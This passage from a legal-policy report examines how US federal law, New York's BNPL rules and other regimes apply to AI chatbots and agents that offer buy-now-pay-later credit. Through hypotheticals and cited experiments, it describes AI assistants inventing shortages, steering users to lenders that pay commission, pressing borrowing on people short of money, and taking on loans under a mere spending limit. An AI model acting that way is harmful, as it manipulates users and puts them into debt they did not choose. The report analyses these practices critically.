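If Dana were in the US, she would therefore have no federal right to an affordability check on her interest-free, three-payment phone loan. Foreign rules may help her a little. *Amid deregulation, US BNPL firms look to Europe for guidance* (Winokur Munk, 2026) reports that BNPL lenders may tighten their checks because of regulation outside the US.

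### Unfair, deceptive or abusive

The Consumer Financial Protection Act of 2010 bans unfair, deceptive and abusive practices in consumer finance, and each of the three has its own legal test. The Act applies to pay-in-four loans even where the Truth in Lending Act doesn't.

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to their decision. The manipulative reply about the boots would probably count as deceptive because it invents a shortage and presents $40 as the whole cost. An enforcer wouldn't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive, which helps when a language model wrote the words. Deception is harder to prove against chatbots that rely more on emphasis and tone than on false claims, as those in Salvi and colleagues' experiment did.

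A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to customers or competition. Small losses can count as substantial injury if they affect many people. If a chatbot leads 100,000 people to incur one $8 late fee each, they lose $800,000 in total. The company's best defence is that each customer could have read the repayment schedule and declined. That defence fails if a buying agent takes out a loan just because the payments fit a monthly spending limit, since the user had no chance to refuse. The unfairness test is therefore easier to meet for unauthorised borrowing than for persuasion.

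A practice is abusive if it materially interferes with a customer's ability to understand a term of the product. It is also abusive if the company takes unreasonable advantage of any of these:

- **The customer's lack of understanding of the product's risks, costs or conditions.** If a shopper types "so it's $40 altogether?" and the chatbot answers "Shall I set it up?", the transcript is strong evidence. A checkout page seldom leaves such a clear record of what the customer misunderstood.
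- **The customer's inability to protect their own interests.** This could cover the payday loans that most of Wu and colleagues' models recommended to a user in serious financial trouble. The company would argue that a person short of money can still compare loans or turn them down.
- **The customer's reasonable reliance on the company to act in their interests.** This could cover an assistant that offers to find the best way to pay and then recommends whichever lender pays the most.

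Reasonable reliance best fits a trusted assistant that earns money by recommending credit. An enforcer wouldn't need to find a false statement or prove substantial injury, so the small size of most BNPL loans would matter less. Reasonable reliance would fit a shop's assistant less well, because people expect a shop to be selling.

A platform could argue that it disclosed its commission, so nobody could reasonably believe it was acting only for them. But in Greubel and colleagues' experiment, telling people that a bank's bonus depended on their choice barely reduced the influence of its chatbot. People may well keep relying on an assistant after a disclosure, and a court would have to decide whether that reliance is reasonable.

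The platform could also argue that the Act doesn't cover it. The customer has to rely on a "covered person", broadly a company that provides a consumer financial product or service. Those services can include arranging loans or giving financial advice, but a general assistant that mentions a payment plan in passing may do neither.

### What the CFPB wrote about chatbots and steering

The CFPB has published two documents that are directly relevant to AI-mediated credit offers. The first, *Chatbots in consumer finance*, came out in June 2023 and is mostly about customer service. The CFPB estimated that 37% of Americans had used a bank's chatbot in 2022 and found that all ten of the largest commercial banks had one. Customers complained of "doom loops", in which the chatbot kept repeating unhelpful answers and never passed them to a person. One customer feared a late fee because the chatbot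 didn't help them make a payment due that day.

The bureau warned that companies can be liable if a chatbot gives wrong information or fails to recognise that a customer is disputing a charge. It said little about selling, though it noted that a company might invest in promoting products through its automated systems at the expense of making those systems reliable.

The second document was a 2024 circular, *Preferencing and steering practices by digital intermediaries for consumer financial products*, which comes much closer to the problem of a paid assistant. It covered comparison tools, including chatbots, and lead generators, which sell lenders the details of people who want loans. The CFPB concluded that these companies can act abusively if they steer people who reasonably rely on them towards products that pay the companies more.

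In one of the CFPB's examples, a tool asks users about their preferences, perhaps through a chatbot, and then presents the product that pays the tool's operator the most as their "match". In another, a lender pays only if it receives at least 1,000 applications within 14 days, and on day 13 the tool steers more users to that lender. The CFPB was less concerned about companies that take commission but ignore it when choosing what to recommend. In its view, evidence that users don't realise money affects the recommendations also supports reasonable reliance. Salvi and colleagues found evidence of this kind for books, where readers identified few of the titles that the chatbot had pushed.

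The circular dealt with steering people from one financial product to another. It didn't discuss an assistant that steers someone towards a loan when they could have waited until payday, though the Act's wording about the customer's interests seems broad enough to cover that.

The industry disliked the circular. A post on LexBlog complained that the CFPB wanted to restrict "common and useful advertising practices" without formal rulemaking or explicit legal authority.

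On 12 May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents, including the steering circular, the BNPL rule and its 2023 policy statement on abusive practices. The chatbot report wasn't among them, so it still stands, but it never imposed any duties, as one of its footnotes makes clear.

The bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, gave three reasons for the withdrawal in the notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The bureau would issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the cost of compliance. It was cutting enforcement, so it had no pressing need for guidance. And nobody was entitled to rely on guidance, because it generally isn't binding. Vought also argued that some of the documents had imposed burdens on companies without the public consultation that a formal rule requires.

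The procedural objection has some merit, because a company that fears an investigation may treat a non-binding circular as law. But Vought didn't argue that the circular misread the Act, and he wrote that the withdrawals were "not necessarily final". The ban on abusive practices is unchanged, and a court could adopt the circular's reasoning about steering. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in consumer cases.

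### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a separate ban on unfair or deceptive practices across most of the economy. It can't enforce the ban against banks, but it generally can against AI platforms, shops and non-bank lenders. It doesn't have to show that a platform provides a financial service, which makes it the more obvious federal enforcer against a general assistant. But it can't use the abusive standard, so it would have to argue a case about misplaced trust as one about deception.

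According to the CFPB's circular, the FTC alleged in 2017 that Blue Global, a lead generator, had promised to match people with the loans that had the best terms but sold their details indiscriminately. An assistant that promised "the best plan for you" and then recommended the lender with the highest commission would risk a similar case.

In 2022 the FTC took action against Credit Karma, a website that recommends credit cards, for telling people they were "pre-approved". Nearly a third of those who applied were turned down. The company had tested different wordings and found that "pre-approved" got more clicks than a less certain phrase. A company that tests a chatbot's replies to see which sell the most loans will create similar records, which the FTC could use as evidence.

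The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first breach of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, and a 2021 Supreme Court ruling made it harder for the agency to win refunds for customers.

### Equal credit and conversation

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex, age and income from public assistance. The regulation under the Act also restricts statements that would discourage people, on any of those grounds, from applying, which limits what a chatbot may say before anyone applies. The restriction covers companies that regularly refer people to lenders as well as lenders themselves, so it could apply to an AI platform. In November 2025, the CFPB proposed narrowing it.

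A conversation can also count as a credit application. If a lender's chatbot asks about someone's income and then tells them they wouldn't qualify, the lender may in effect have refused them credit, and would normally have to notify them and give specific reasons. The Congressional Research Service suggests that this duty may extend to pay-in-four loans, although the regulation exempts some interest-free credit repaid in four instalments or fewer. The CFPB has withdrawn two circulars on how lenders that use complex algorithms should explain refusals.

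The Act does much less to protect someone whom a chatbot persuades to accept a loan. It would help if the chatbot offered women worse terms or pushed expensive loans mainly at one racial group, but a chatbot that pressed everyone equally hard to borrow wouldn't breach it.

### Who is enforcing the law in 2026

Vought's notice committed the CFPB to enforcing only where a statute requires it to. He argued that companies had been facing duplicate investigations because the FTC, the Department of Justice, the banking regulators and the states already do much of the same work. The bureau has also asked courts to dismiss cases it had brought, according to Morgan Lewis' *CFPB revokes guidance in sweeping rollback of agency policies and priorities* (2025). In July 2025 Congress nearly halved the cap on what the bureau can draw from the Federal Reserve.

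The argument about duplication is weakest for abusive practices. The FTC can't enforce the ban on them and customers can't sue under it, so enforcement depends heavily on the banking regulators and state attorneys general. A company that relies on the current lull in enforcement is also taking a risk, because the CFPB generally has three years from discovering a violation to bring a case. New leadership could pursue a company in 2029 for what its chatbot wrote in 2026.

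### How bank regulators left out AI agents

On 17 April 2026 the three main federal banking regulators replaced their guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models, including credit-scoring models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, explains in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the new guidance doesn't cover generative or agentic AI because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance can therefore apply to the statistical model that scores a borrower, but not to the AI agent that persuades them to apply. The EU's AI Act similarly distinguishes between scoring borrowers and selling them credit.

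The regulators' reason has some merit, since detailed guidance on AI agents could be out of date within months. Critics reply that banks already use the technology. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, a commentary in American Banker, argues that bankers must now solve many of the problems themselves.

The guidance omits AI agents, but including them would have created few firm duties, because the guidance isn't enforceable and the OCC promises not to criticise a bank for failing to follow it. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that banks must still manage the risks of AI agents under the expectations that apply to their other activities. Banks must also obey consumer law, whatever software they use.

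The regulators said in April that they would soon request information on how banks use AI, including agents. By June they were also questioning banks privately but had not yet told them what to do, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

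*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that by October, regulators were stepping up efforts to contain the risks of AI. But they were mainly worried about cyberattacks and financial stability. A chatbot that persuades thousands of people to take $120 loans they can't afford wouldn't be a cyberattack or threaten financial stability, so this scrutiny could easily miss it.

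## What have US states added?

States have so far added little that borrowers can use. New York has passed the first comprehensive state law on buy now, pay later (BNPL) loans, which requires a check on borrowers that federal law doesn't, but it isn't in force yet. Its draft rules could treat some AI platforms as lenders. They would most easily cover a chatbot that people open in order to borrow, and might not cover one that persuades people to borrow.

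### A law waiting for its rules

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Buy-Now-Pay-Later Act on 9 May 2025, three days before the CFPB withdrew its rule on pay-in-four loans. The Act leaves most of the detail to the state's Department of Financial Services and takes effect 180 days after the department issues its rules, according to the New York State Senate's *§ 736. Definitions* (2025).

The department published an informal draft on 23 February 2026 and a formal proposal on 15 July. Comments closed on 14 September. *Holiday shoppers put $1.1 billion on installment plans* (2026) reports that the rules were still a proposal on 4 December. Even if the department had adopted them that day, they couldn't have taken effect before June 2027. Existing lenders would then have 45 days to apply for a licence and could keep lending while they waited for an answer.

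In the meantime, New Yorkers have only the terms their lenders offer. On Cyber Monday, US shoppers used BNPL for a record $1.1 billion of online purchases, about 7% of the day's total. In a NerdWallet survey, 38% of adults who planned to spend on the holidays expected to use instalment plans, and 38% of that group expected trouble paying in full and on time.

The Act covers much more than pay-in-four loans. It applies to any closed-end loan (a fixed sum with an end date) for a particular purchase of goods or services other than a motor vehicle. Quinn (2026), in *New York Advances Buy-Now-Pay Later Regulation With Some Significant Changes*, notes that the loan can carry interest and have any number of payments. Shops' own credit is mostly exempt, but a lender can't avoid the Act by buying the goods and reselling them to the customer on instalments. The UK has also closed this loophole.

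Under section 746 of the Act, which FindLaw (2026) reproduces, a loan made without a licence is void and the lender can't collect even the principal. Someone who borrowed $90 from an unlicensed lender for a pair of boots would owe nothing.

### What the rules would change

New York's July proposal would cap interest at 16% a year and most penalty fees at $8, according to Steptoe's *NY DFS Unveils Proposed BNPL Regulations* (2026). The fee cap would change little, because lenders that charge late fees typically charge $7 or $8 already. Total penalty fees could not exceed the amount the customer originally borrowed, which is looser than the limit many lenders set themselves, usually 25% of the purchase price. For a $240 coat with $60 paid at purchase, New York would allow up to $180 in fees, while the usual lender limit would be $60.

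The interest cap could matter more. Cooley's *NYDFS Proposes Rules to Enact Buy Now, Pay Later Statute* explains that interest would include any charge for making the loan or for making an instalment of it. Zip's instalment fee, which can work out at over 31% a year, looks like such a charge.

Other proposed rules cover late and failed payments. A lender couldn't charge a late fee unless it had told the customer the due date at least seven days ahead. After two failed attempts to take a payment by the same method, it would need new permission to try again, which should spare some borrowers repeated overdraft fees. Orrick's *NYDFS proposes rule to implement state BNPL licensing and consumer protection framework* (2026) notes that the lender would also have to apply payments to the principal before interest or fees.

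Customers would also get one place to see and manage all their loans from the same lender. Mayer Brown's *New York’s BNPL Law Takes One Step Closer to the Finish Line* (2026) lists what this place must show, including the total owed and the date and size of the next payment. This would help someone with several loans from one lender, but someone who borrows from three lenders would still have to add up the three totals.

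Before each loan, the lender would have to do "reasonable risk-based underwriting" that considers at least the customer's income and debts. Steptoe expects this to be a significant change for pay-in-four lenders, which now rely on quick checks of each transaction. The benefit to borrowers is less certain. Fox Rothschild's *New York Rolls Out Nation's First Comprehensive Buy Now, Pay Later Regulations* describes the checks as ability-to-repay assessments, but "risk-based" could also refer to the lender's own risk. Dana, who paid off her phone by cutting her food budget, might well pass, because rent and food aren't debts and a lender could meet the minimum without asking about them.

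### What a lender's chatbot could still say

The proposal requires lenders to disclose the terms in a form that an online customer can't avoid, and the customer must acknowledge receiving them. A link that the customer may ignore isn't enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Unveils Sweeping Regulatory Framework for Buy-Now-Pay-Later Lenders*, which analyses the February draft. In a chat, the simplest solution would be a panel that the customer has to confirm before the conversation moves to payment.

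If a buying agent acknowledges the disclosure, its user may never see the terms. The rule calls for the *consumer* to acknowledge receipt, so a lender would be safest showing the disclosure screen to the user, as in the EU.

The February draft also required any advertisement that mentioned the size of a payment, such as "it's only $30 today!", to show the total and the time to repay just as prominently, according to Orrick's *New York Proposes Comprehensive BNPL Rule* (2026). If a chatbot's reply counts as an advertisement, the lender couldn't put the instalment in the message and the total in a panel further down. The lender would also have to keep the replies for seven years, so an investigator could see which ones it had used to sell loans. As with federal advertising rules, though, a reply written for one customer may not count as an advertisement.

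The rules on data come closest to tackling persuasion itself. The February draft required a lender to get separate consent before using a customer's non-public information for anything other than making a particular loan, including targeted advertising and cross-selling products the customer hadn't asked for. The lender couldn't make consent a condition of the loan or display "yes" more prominently than "no", and it had to ask again every year. The July proposal still requires specific consent, according to Steptoe.

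Suppose a customer tells a lender's chatbot in March that her hours at work have been cut. The lender couldn't use that in April to time an offer of more credit unless she had agreed to that use. But if she mentions it while arranging a loan, the chatbot could probably use it in that conversation, because the conversation is connected with making that loan. Whether the chatbot could then tell her "After the week you've had, you deserve something nice" would therefore depend on the rules on deception and unfairness.

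Those rules would apply too. The Act forbids lenders from using any scheme to mislead a borrower, according to Counsel Stack's *§ 744. Acts prohibited* (2026), and the proposal ties its ban on deceptive or unfair practices to the state's general consumer law. An invented shortage of boots would be easy to challenge, but a chatbot that praises borrowing and describes waiting flatly would be as hard to challenge here as it is elsewhere.

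### When a shopping chatbot would count as a lender

The duties fall on a "BNPL lender", which under the Act includes a company that lends no money but runs a platform, software or system whose "primary purpose" is to let third parties offer BNPL loans. This clearly covers a company like Affirm, which runs the app while partner banks originate nearly all its loans.

The February draft changed the test to whether "a substantial purpose of the consumer's interaction" with the platform is to obtain BNPL loans from third parties. It also covered indirect interactions. Cooley describes the July proposal as applying to lenders on the same basis as the draft.

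The same chatbot can pass one test and fail the other. ChatGPT has many purposes besides arranging loans, so it fails the Act's test however many loans it arranges. The draft's test instead depends on why the person was using it. "Substantial" is also easier to meet than "primary", since someone can have two substantial purposes at once, such as choosing a sofa and finding a way to pay for it.

| What the person does | The Act's "primary purpose" test | The draft's "substantial purpose" test |
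|---|---|---|
| Uses an app built to arrange BNPL loans from partner banks | Meets it | Meets it |
| Asks a general assistant to find a pay-later plan for a chosen sofa, and applies through it | Fails it | Probably meets it |
| Asks a shop's assistant for boots, then accepts its suggestion of pay-in-four | Fails it | Unclear |
| Tells an agent to buy boots, and the agent chooses credit | Fails it | Probably fails it |
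| Asks a general assistant how pay-in-four works | Fails it | Fails it, since the person isn't obtaining a loan |

Most AI-mediated offers would fall in the third row, where the answer depends on what counts as the "interaction". The shop would argue that its customer came for boots. The department could reply that by the time she typed "yes, split it", she was using the assistant to get a loan. If the test is applied to all of an assistant's users together, the shop has the better case, since BNPL paid for only about 7% of online spending on Cyber Monday.

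The Act also excludes companies whose transactions are "isolated, incidental or occasional", but that wouldn't help a large platform much. If an assistant handled a million purchases a month and 7% of them used BNPL, it would help arrange 70,000 loans a month. Those loans might be incidental to the shopping, but they would hardly be isolated or occasional.

As the fourth row shows, the test is least likely to cover an agent that puts someone into debt unasked, because a person who never meant to borrow has no purpose of obtaining a loan. Persuasion raises the same problem. A user who opens an assistant to find a lender has a clear purpose, but one who came to buy boots acquires it only because the assistant talked them into it. A test based on the platform's aims, such as whether it earns money when users borrow, would fit persuasion much better.

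The draft test could also be challenged in court, because a department can't normally rewrite the statute it administers. Mayer Brown's *NYDFS Teases Extensive New BNPL Requirements in Pre-Proposal Rulemaking Activity* (2026) makes this argument about a different part of the definition, which covers investors who buy loans made by others. The argument seems at least as strong against replacing "primary" with "substantial" and the platform's purpose with the consumer's. If the department tried to require a license for a general assistant, the assistant's provider would have good reason to sue.

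If it lost, the platform would need a licence, or an authorisation if the state already regulates it. It would have to meet the data and disclosure rules and make sure someone had checked the borrower. It could presumably leave the check to the lender, since the Act lets a company "cause" underwriting "to be performed". It is less clear that its users' loans would be void while it was unlicensed, because that penalty depends on who *made* the loan.

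### What the industry and consumer groups think

Large lenders have responded fairly politely to the rules. In February, Affirm told Newsday that it supports checks on every transaction, limits on late fees and reporting of all BNPL loans to credit bureaus. Affirm was already reporting all its pay-in-four loans, so a reporting requirement would cost its rivals more than it would cost Affirm. Klarna said it had always had "strong safeguards" and was reviewing the draft.

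Trade groups focused on how the rules were drafted. The American Financial Services Association's *Draft Pre-Proposed New 3 NYCRR Part 423* (2026) asked the department to align the rules with the state's existing law on retail instalment sales. Davis Wright Tremaine objected that the draft borrows from rules for credit cards. A monthly statement makes sense for a card with one due date, but could confuse someone whose loans have different schedules. This criticism is fair for the statements, but less so for the disclosures and the checks on borrowers.

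Consumer Reports says in *New York proposes new rules to protect buy now pay later borrowers* that the February draft would give New Yorkers stronger protection than any other state offers. NCLC (2025) had earlier warned that companies could avoid the Act, which covers only closed-end loans, by offering a credit line with split payments instead. NCLC compared one such product, which lets tenants put off half the rent for half a month, to a payday loan. It urged the department to use its other powers, including the law against deceptive practices, to prevent this kind of evasion.

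New York's BNPL rules also wouldn't apply when an AI agent pays with a credit card already in the user's wallet, because the card is open-end credit.

### New York asks who is paying the assistant

The department knows that AI agents may need their own rules. Its acting superintendent, Kaitlin Asrow, said in June 2026 that it was working out how existing consumer protections should apply to AI shopping agents, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York’s Financial Regulator Turns its Attention to Agentic Commerce*.

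In the week of 30 November, the department followed this with a request for information on AI agents that deal with consumers. Insurance Journal's *New York Regulator Wants to Know How AI Is Being Used* (2026) reports that the questions cover four areas:

- uses, benefits and risks
- data use and training
- agents' actions and the controls on them
- cybersecurity risks

The department has already identified people using agents to compare prices, make purchases and manage their money, and it asks firms what safeguards could reduce the risks. Its questions about actions and controls are the most relevant to an agent that borrows to stay within a spending limit. A useful answer would explain when the agent has to stop and ask its user, and whether the lender can tell that the agent has asked.

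The department also wants to know who pays for an AI assistant's recommendations of products such as credit cards and bank accounts, according to PYMNTS's *New York Regulators Examine the Business Behind AI Financial Advice* (2026). The answers could show whether lenders pay AI platforms commissions, though they might not reveal indirect gains such as higher advertising bids.

The request creates no duties. Asrow said that the answers would inform future policy, so any resulting rule is probably a long way off.

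### Other states

Illinois enacted its own BNPL law on 26 June 2026. It sets up licensing, supervision and enforcement, according to PYMNTS's *Illinois Expands Regulatory Reach with Sweeping BNPL Licensing Law* (2026). Industry and consumer groups both criticized the bill (Pizzolato, *Industry and consumer groups pan Illinois' potential BNPL law*, 2026). Lenders that operate nationally now have to prepare for two state regimes, and other states may follow.

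State attorneys general can act without new laws. American Banker's *New York's BNPL regs take shape amid a CFPB vacuum* reports that seven of them have asked the largest BNPL companies for data. The companies' answers could provide some of the data missing since the CFPB's last count of loan stacking, which covers 2022. In September 2026, attorneys general also warned Congress that AI threatens the financial system, as Pape reports.

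New York's attorney general, Letitia James, created a unit in November to enforce the law on AI. According to PYMNTS's *New York Creates AI Enforcement Unit as States Step Up Oversight* (2026), the unit will mainly enforce the state's safety law for the most advanced models. That law has little to do with shopping, but the unit's remit also covers chatbots, so the state will have staff who know how to investigate them.

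General AI laws in other states mostly concern decisions about people. Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 but later postponed it. The original version covered systems that play a substantial part in decisions such as whether to grant a loan and on what terms. It would have given people refused credit an explanation and a chance to appeal, with human review where feasible. California's privacy regulator has adopted rules that let people opt out of automated lending decisions, unless the business offers an appeal to a human. Businesses have until January 2027 to comply. Like the EU's right to a review, the Colorado and California measures mainly help people whom a lender has refused. California's rules also exclude advertising from the decisions they cover.

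An older California law is more relevant. Since 2019, it has banned companies from trying to sell people things by misleading them into thinking a bot is human. Like the EU's duty to disclose AI, it does little for people who already know they are talking to a bot.

### What federal law could override

Federal law can pre-empt, or override, state law. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year freeze on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force that would challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't overturn a state law by itself, so the administration needs a court or Congress to do so.

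New York's BNPL Act would probably survive a freeze on state AI laws. It applies to a loan whether a person, a web page or a chatbot offers it, and the 2025 freeze allowed general laws that treat AI like other technology. State bans on deceptive selling should survive for the same reasons. A rule that applied only to AI agents would be more likely to be blocked. If New York's request for information leads to rules on commissions, the department would be safer applying them to every company that recommends loans.

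Banking law is a more immediate obstacle. The Act exempts national banks from licensing, and Mayer Brown expects federal law to override many of New York's limits on their loans. Banks chartered by other states can often charge New Yorkers the interest rates their home states allow. Since BNPL companies rely heavily on partner banks, the 16% cap may not apply to some of the loans most likely to exceed it.

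The Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Cantero* gives New York some room to regulate national banks, because it requires courts to look more closely at how a state rule affects a national bank before setting the rule aside. Mayer Brown thinks New York has drafted its rules to reach as far as the courts eventually allow. Law firms already disagree about whether the proposed rules cover national banks. Steptoe describes the banks as outside the rules altogether, while Cooley and Mayer Brown say they are exempt only from the licensing requirement.

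## Who is responsible when the assistant belongs to neither lender nor shop?

The lender, which never sees the conversation, has most of the legal duties. The platform that writes the conversation has few of its own, so neither party's duties cover some of the conduct.

In an invented case, Leah tells a general assistant that she is short of money until payday on Friday and needs a winter coat. The assistant suggests one for 240 (pounds, euros or dollars) and proposes paying a third-party lender in four interest-free payments of 60, the first due today. When Leah writes that 240 is a lot, the assistant replies that she needs only 60 now and that a good coat lasts for years. When she writes that she dislikes owing money, it replies that the plan charges no interest. Both answers are true. But the assistant never suggests a cheaper coat or waiting until Friday, and it doesn't mention that the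 lender pays the assistant's platform 6 for each new loan. Leah accepts, pays 60 and owes 180.

### One coat under four sets of rules

The EU column assumes that Leah's government has put the EU directives into national law. Federal law applies in both US columns.

| Question | UK | EU | New York | Most other US states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must anyone check affordability? | Yes, the lender | Yes, the lender | Not until the new rules take effect, then the lender | No |
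| Is the platform an intermediary? | Not one that needs a licence | Probably | Not under the Act, unclear under the draft rules | Unclear |
| Did it have to disclose the commission? | Probably | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Was the pressure unlawful? | Probably not | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Who pays if it was? | The platform, if the CMA acts, and possibly the lender | The platform, under national law | The platform, if Leah can prove a loss | Depends on the state |

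Only the answers on affordability are firm. In the EU, the platform's status depends on whether it helped Leah apply or only linked to the lender's site. If it helped, it probably has to pass her remark about money on to the lender, but it doesn't have to if it only linked.

The platform probably had to disclose its commission everywhere, though mostly under general rules on honest selling. In the UK, a licensed credit broker must disclose a commission that could affect its recommendation, but this platform needs no licence, so the remaining rule is the ban on misleading omissions. In the US, the FTC's Endorsement Guidelines call for disclosing connections that "might materially affect the weight or credibility" of an endorsement. In the Stanford University brief *Designing Loyalty*, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) argue that the guidelines should in theory cover AI agents, but say it is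 unclear whether regulators will enforce them that way.

Pressure is harder to judge because the assistant told no lies and stopped when Leah agreed. The EU's ban on dark patterns is the closest fit because it covers manipulation without requiring proof of harm. But it is aimed at companies that conclude financial contracts and at their own interfaces. Here the lender concluded the contract and the platform ran the interface, so an authority would probably have to show that the platform was acting on the lender's behalf. The commission deal would help show this. In the US, the best argument is that the platform abused Leah's reasonable reliance on it, which works only if the platform counts as providing a financial service.

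### Who would pay Leah?

Leah may assume that she can complain to someone. Mills reports that about 26% of UK adults trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, yet few realise that the formal routes to redress won't apply. The UK ombudsman could consider what the lender did, but probably not what the assistant wrote. Under section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act, a lender shares liability for a shop's misrepresentations about goods costing more than £100, but the assistant belongs to a platform, not to the shop.

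Leah's best UK argument rests on the rules for financial promotions rather than on pressure. "Four payments of £60" is probably a financial promotion, so an authorised firm had to approve it. If none did, the loan is unenforceable against her unless a court considers it fair to enforce it. The court would ask whether the lender knew that an unlawful promotion had led to the loan, and a lender that pays the platform for each loan may find it hard to deny this. But Leah would have to give back whatever she received under the loan, and because it charges no interest, she might end up little better off.

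In New York, people can sue over a deceptive practice for their actual damages or $50, whichever is greater, but they have to show an injury. The state's highest court held in *Small v. Lorillard Tobacco* (1999) that buying something because of a deception isn't an injury in itself. If Leah's only complaint is that she wouldn't have borrowed had she known about the commission, she will probably lose, though she would have a better case if she had been charged a late fee.

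EU governments must give consumers harmed by unfair practices access to remedies such as compensation or ending the contract, but Leah's contracts are with the shop and the lender. In every column, she would be suing over a small sum. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue more generally that private lawsuits won't hold companies to account for disloyal agents, because the user can't see the breach and usually loses little.

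### What an affordability check can't detect

Suppose Leah has 280 a month left after rent, food and bills. The plan takes 60 every two weeks, or about 130 a month, so she passes any reasonable affordability check.

Suppose another shopper has the same finances. She has wanted this coat since October, has compared it with others, and chooses the payment plan without encouragement. The lender's check uses income, spending, existing debts and the size of the loan. These are the same for both women, so the check must give the same answer, however well designed it is. It tests whether a borrower can repay and uses no information about why she wants to borrow.

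A lender could reply that this doesn't matter. If the check is good, the worst outcome is that Leah buys a nice coat she can afford. Advertisements have always persuaded people to buy things, and the law lets adults make purchases they later regret. This is a strong reply for one small interest-free loan, because a thorough check would prevent most of the serious hardship and nobody can say with confidence that Leah is worse off with the coat.

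An affordability check protects Leah less when the assistant keeps selling. She could carry two such plans at once, at about 260 a month in total, before a check that counted all her debts refused a third. As each plan ends, the assistant can suggest another. Over a year she would spend 3,120 of her 3,360 in spare income on these plans, and every loan would have passed the check. The check limits her borrowing, but a persuasive assistant can keep her just below that limit, with almost nothing left for a broken boiler.

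Persuasion also increases the number of unaffordable loans that an imperfect check lets through. Suppose 1,000 shoppers would apply for credit unprompted, 100 of them can't afford it, and the check catches 80. The lender makes 20 unaffordable loans. An assistant then persuades 500 more people to apply. It makes the offer to people who have mentioned being short of money, so 150 of the 500 can't afford the loan. The check catches 120 of these and lets through 30. Unaffordable loans have risen from 20 to 50, although the check still catches four in five.

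An affordability check also doesn't compare loans. If another lender paid the platform more, the assistant might steer Leah to a plan with 30% interest, which she could also afford. An assistant that helps with the application could influence the check itself, for instance by asking for her income "including overtime" in a month when she happened to work a lot of it.

So a good check makes persuasion much less dangerous, but not harmless.

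### If the facts change

When the lender runs the assistant, the lender's duties mostly cover the conversation. In the UK, the Consumer Duty applies to every reply, and Leah can complain to the ombudsman about the conversation as well as the loan. Her remark about payday is in the lender's records. In the US, the lender clearly provides a financial service, which makes a case about abusive practices simpler. But most states still require no affordability check, and an honest, one-sided sales pitch may be lawful.

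**The agent chooses credit under a standing instruction.** Suppose Leah had told her agent weeks ago to buy a warm coat but never to pay more than 75 at once. It finds a coat at 240 and accepts the instalment plan. Nobody has persuaded her, so the dispute is about whether she agreed to borrow. Under EU law she almost certainly didn't, because a spending limit isn't explicit agreement to a loan.

US law is less helpful. Federal law accepts contracts made by electronic agents if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person being bound. New York's proposed rules would cap a customer's liability for unauthorised use at $50, and Cooley notes that the cap could be lower if the thief obtained less before the customer reported it. The Act borrows its approach from credit card law, where use generally counts as authorised if the cardholder gave someone apparent authority or benefited from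 the purchase. The cap may not protect Leah, because she gave the agent access to her account and has the coat.

Rules on unfair selling also fit this version badly, because they depend on whether a practice changed a consumer's decision. Public Citizen's *Bartholomew & Becher paper on AI shopping agents* describes the wider problem that traditional legal doctrines are based on assumptions about human buyers. The law firm Pinsent Masons makes a similar point about UK payments, where the security checks are designed for transactions started by a person.

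**The assistant is unpaid but biased.** A model might favour payment plans because its training data were full of cheerful articles about them. Leah hears the same pitch and borrows the same 180, but there is no commission to disclose. The platform is no longer an EU credit intermediary, because the definition requires payment, and it has no connection to the lender that the FTC's endorsement rules would require it to disclose. False statements could still be unlawful, but the assistant makes none. Much of the law depends on a company having a financial motive, which helps to catch steering but means the law barely covers accidental bias.

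### Whose words are they?

Enforcing a rule about what a company told a customer first requires showing that the company said it. The best-known ruling on this is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt they could buy a ticket straight away and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The same reply linked to a page explaining that the airline didn't accept applications after travel. Moffatt flew, applied, and got no refund.

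Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. A link to the correct page was no defence, because customers have no reason to know that one part of a website is more reliable than another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees.

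In Leah's case, this reasoning makes the assistant's words the platform's own and weakens the excuse that an accurate repayment schedule appeared further down the screen. But it doesn't make them the lender's words, because Air Canada's chatbot was on Air Canada's own site and discussed its own fares. Negligent misrepresentation also requires a statement that is untrue, inaccurate or misleading, so Leah would have to argue that two true answers and an omission together amounted to a misleading statement.

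Even then, Leah might recover nothing, because Rivers measured the loss as the price paid minus the market value, and she paid 240 for a coat worth 240.

The decision also carries little legal weight. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a post to a mailing list of legal scholars, Hedley (2024) called the decision low-level and its analysis rather superficial. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a commentary on the case, Sookman (2024) sees it as an incremental step from earlier rulings on pre-programmed tools. That is probably why its main point has held up, since it would be odd if a company could escape responsibility for a sentence by having software write it.

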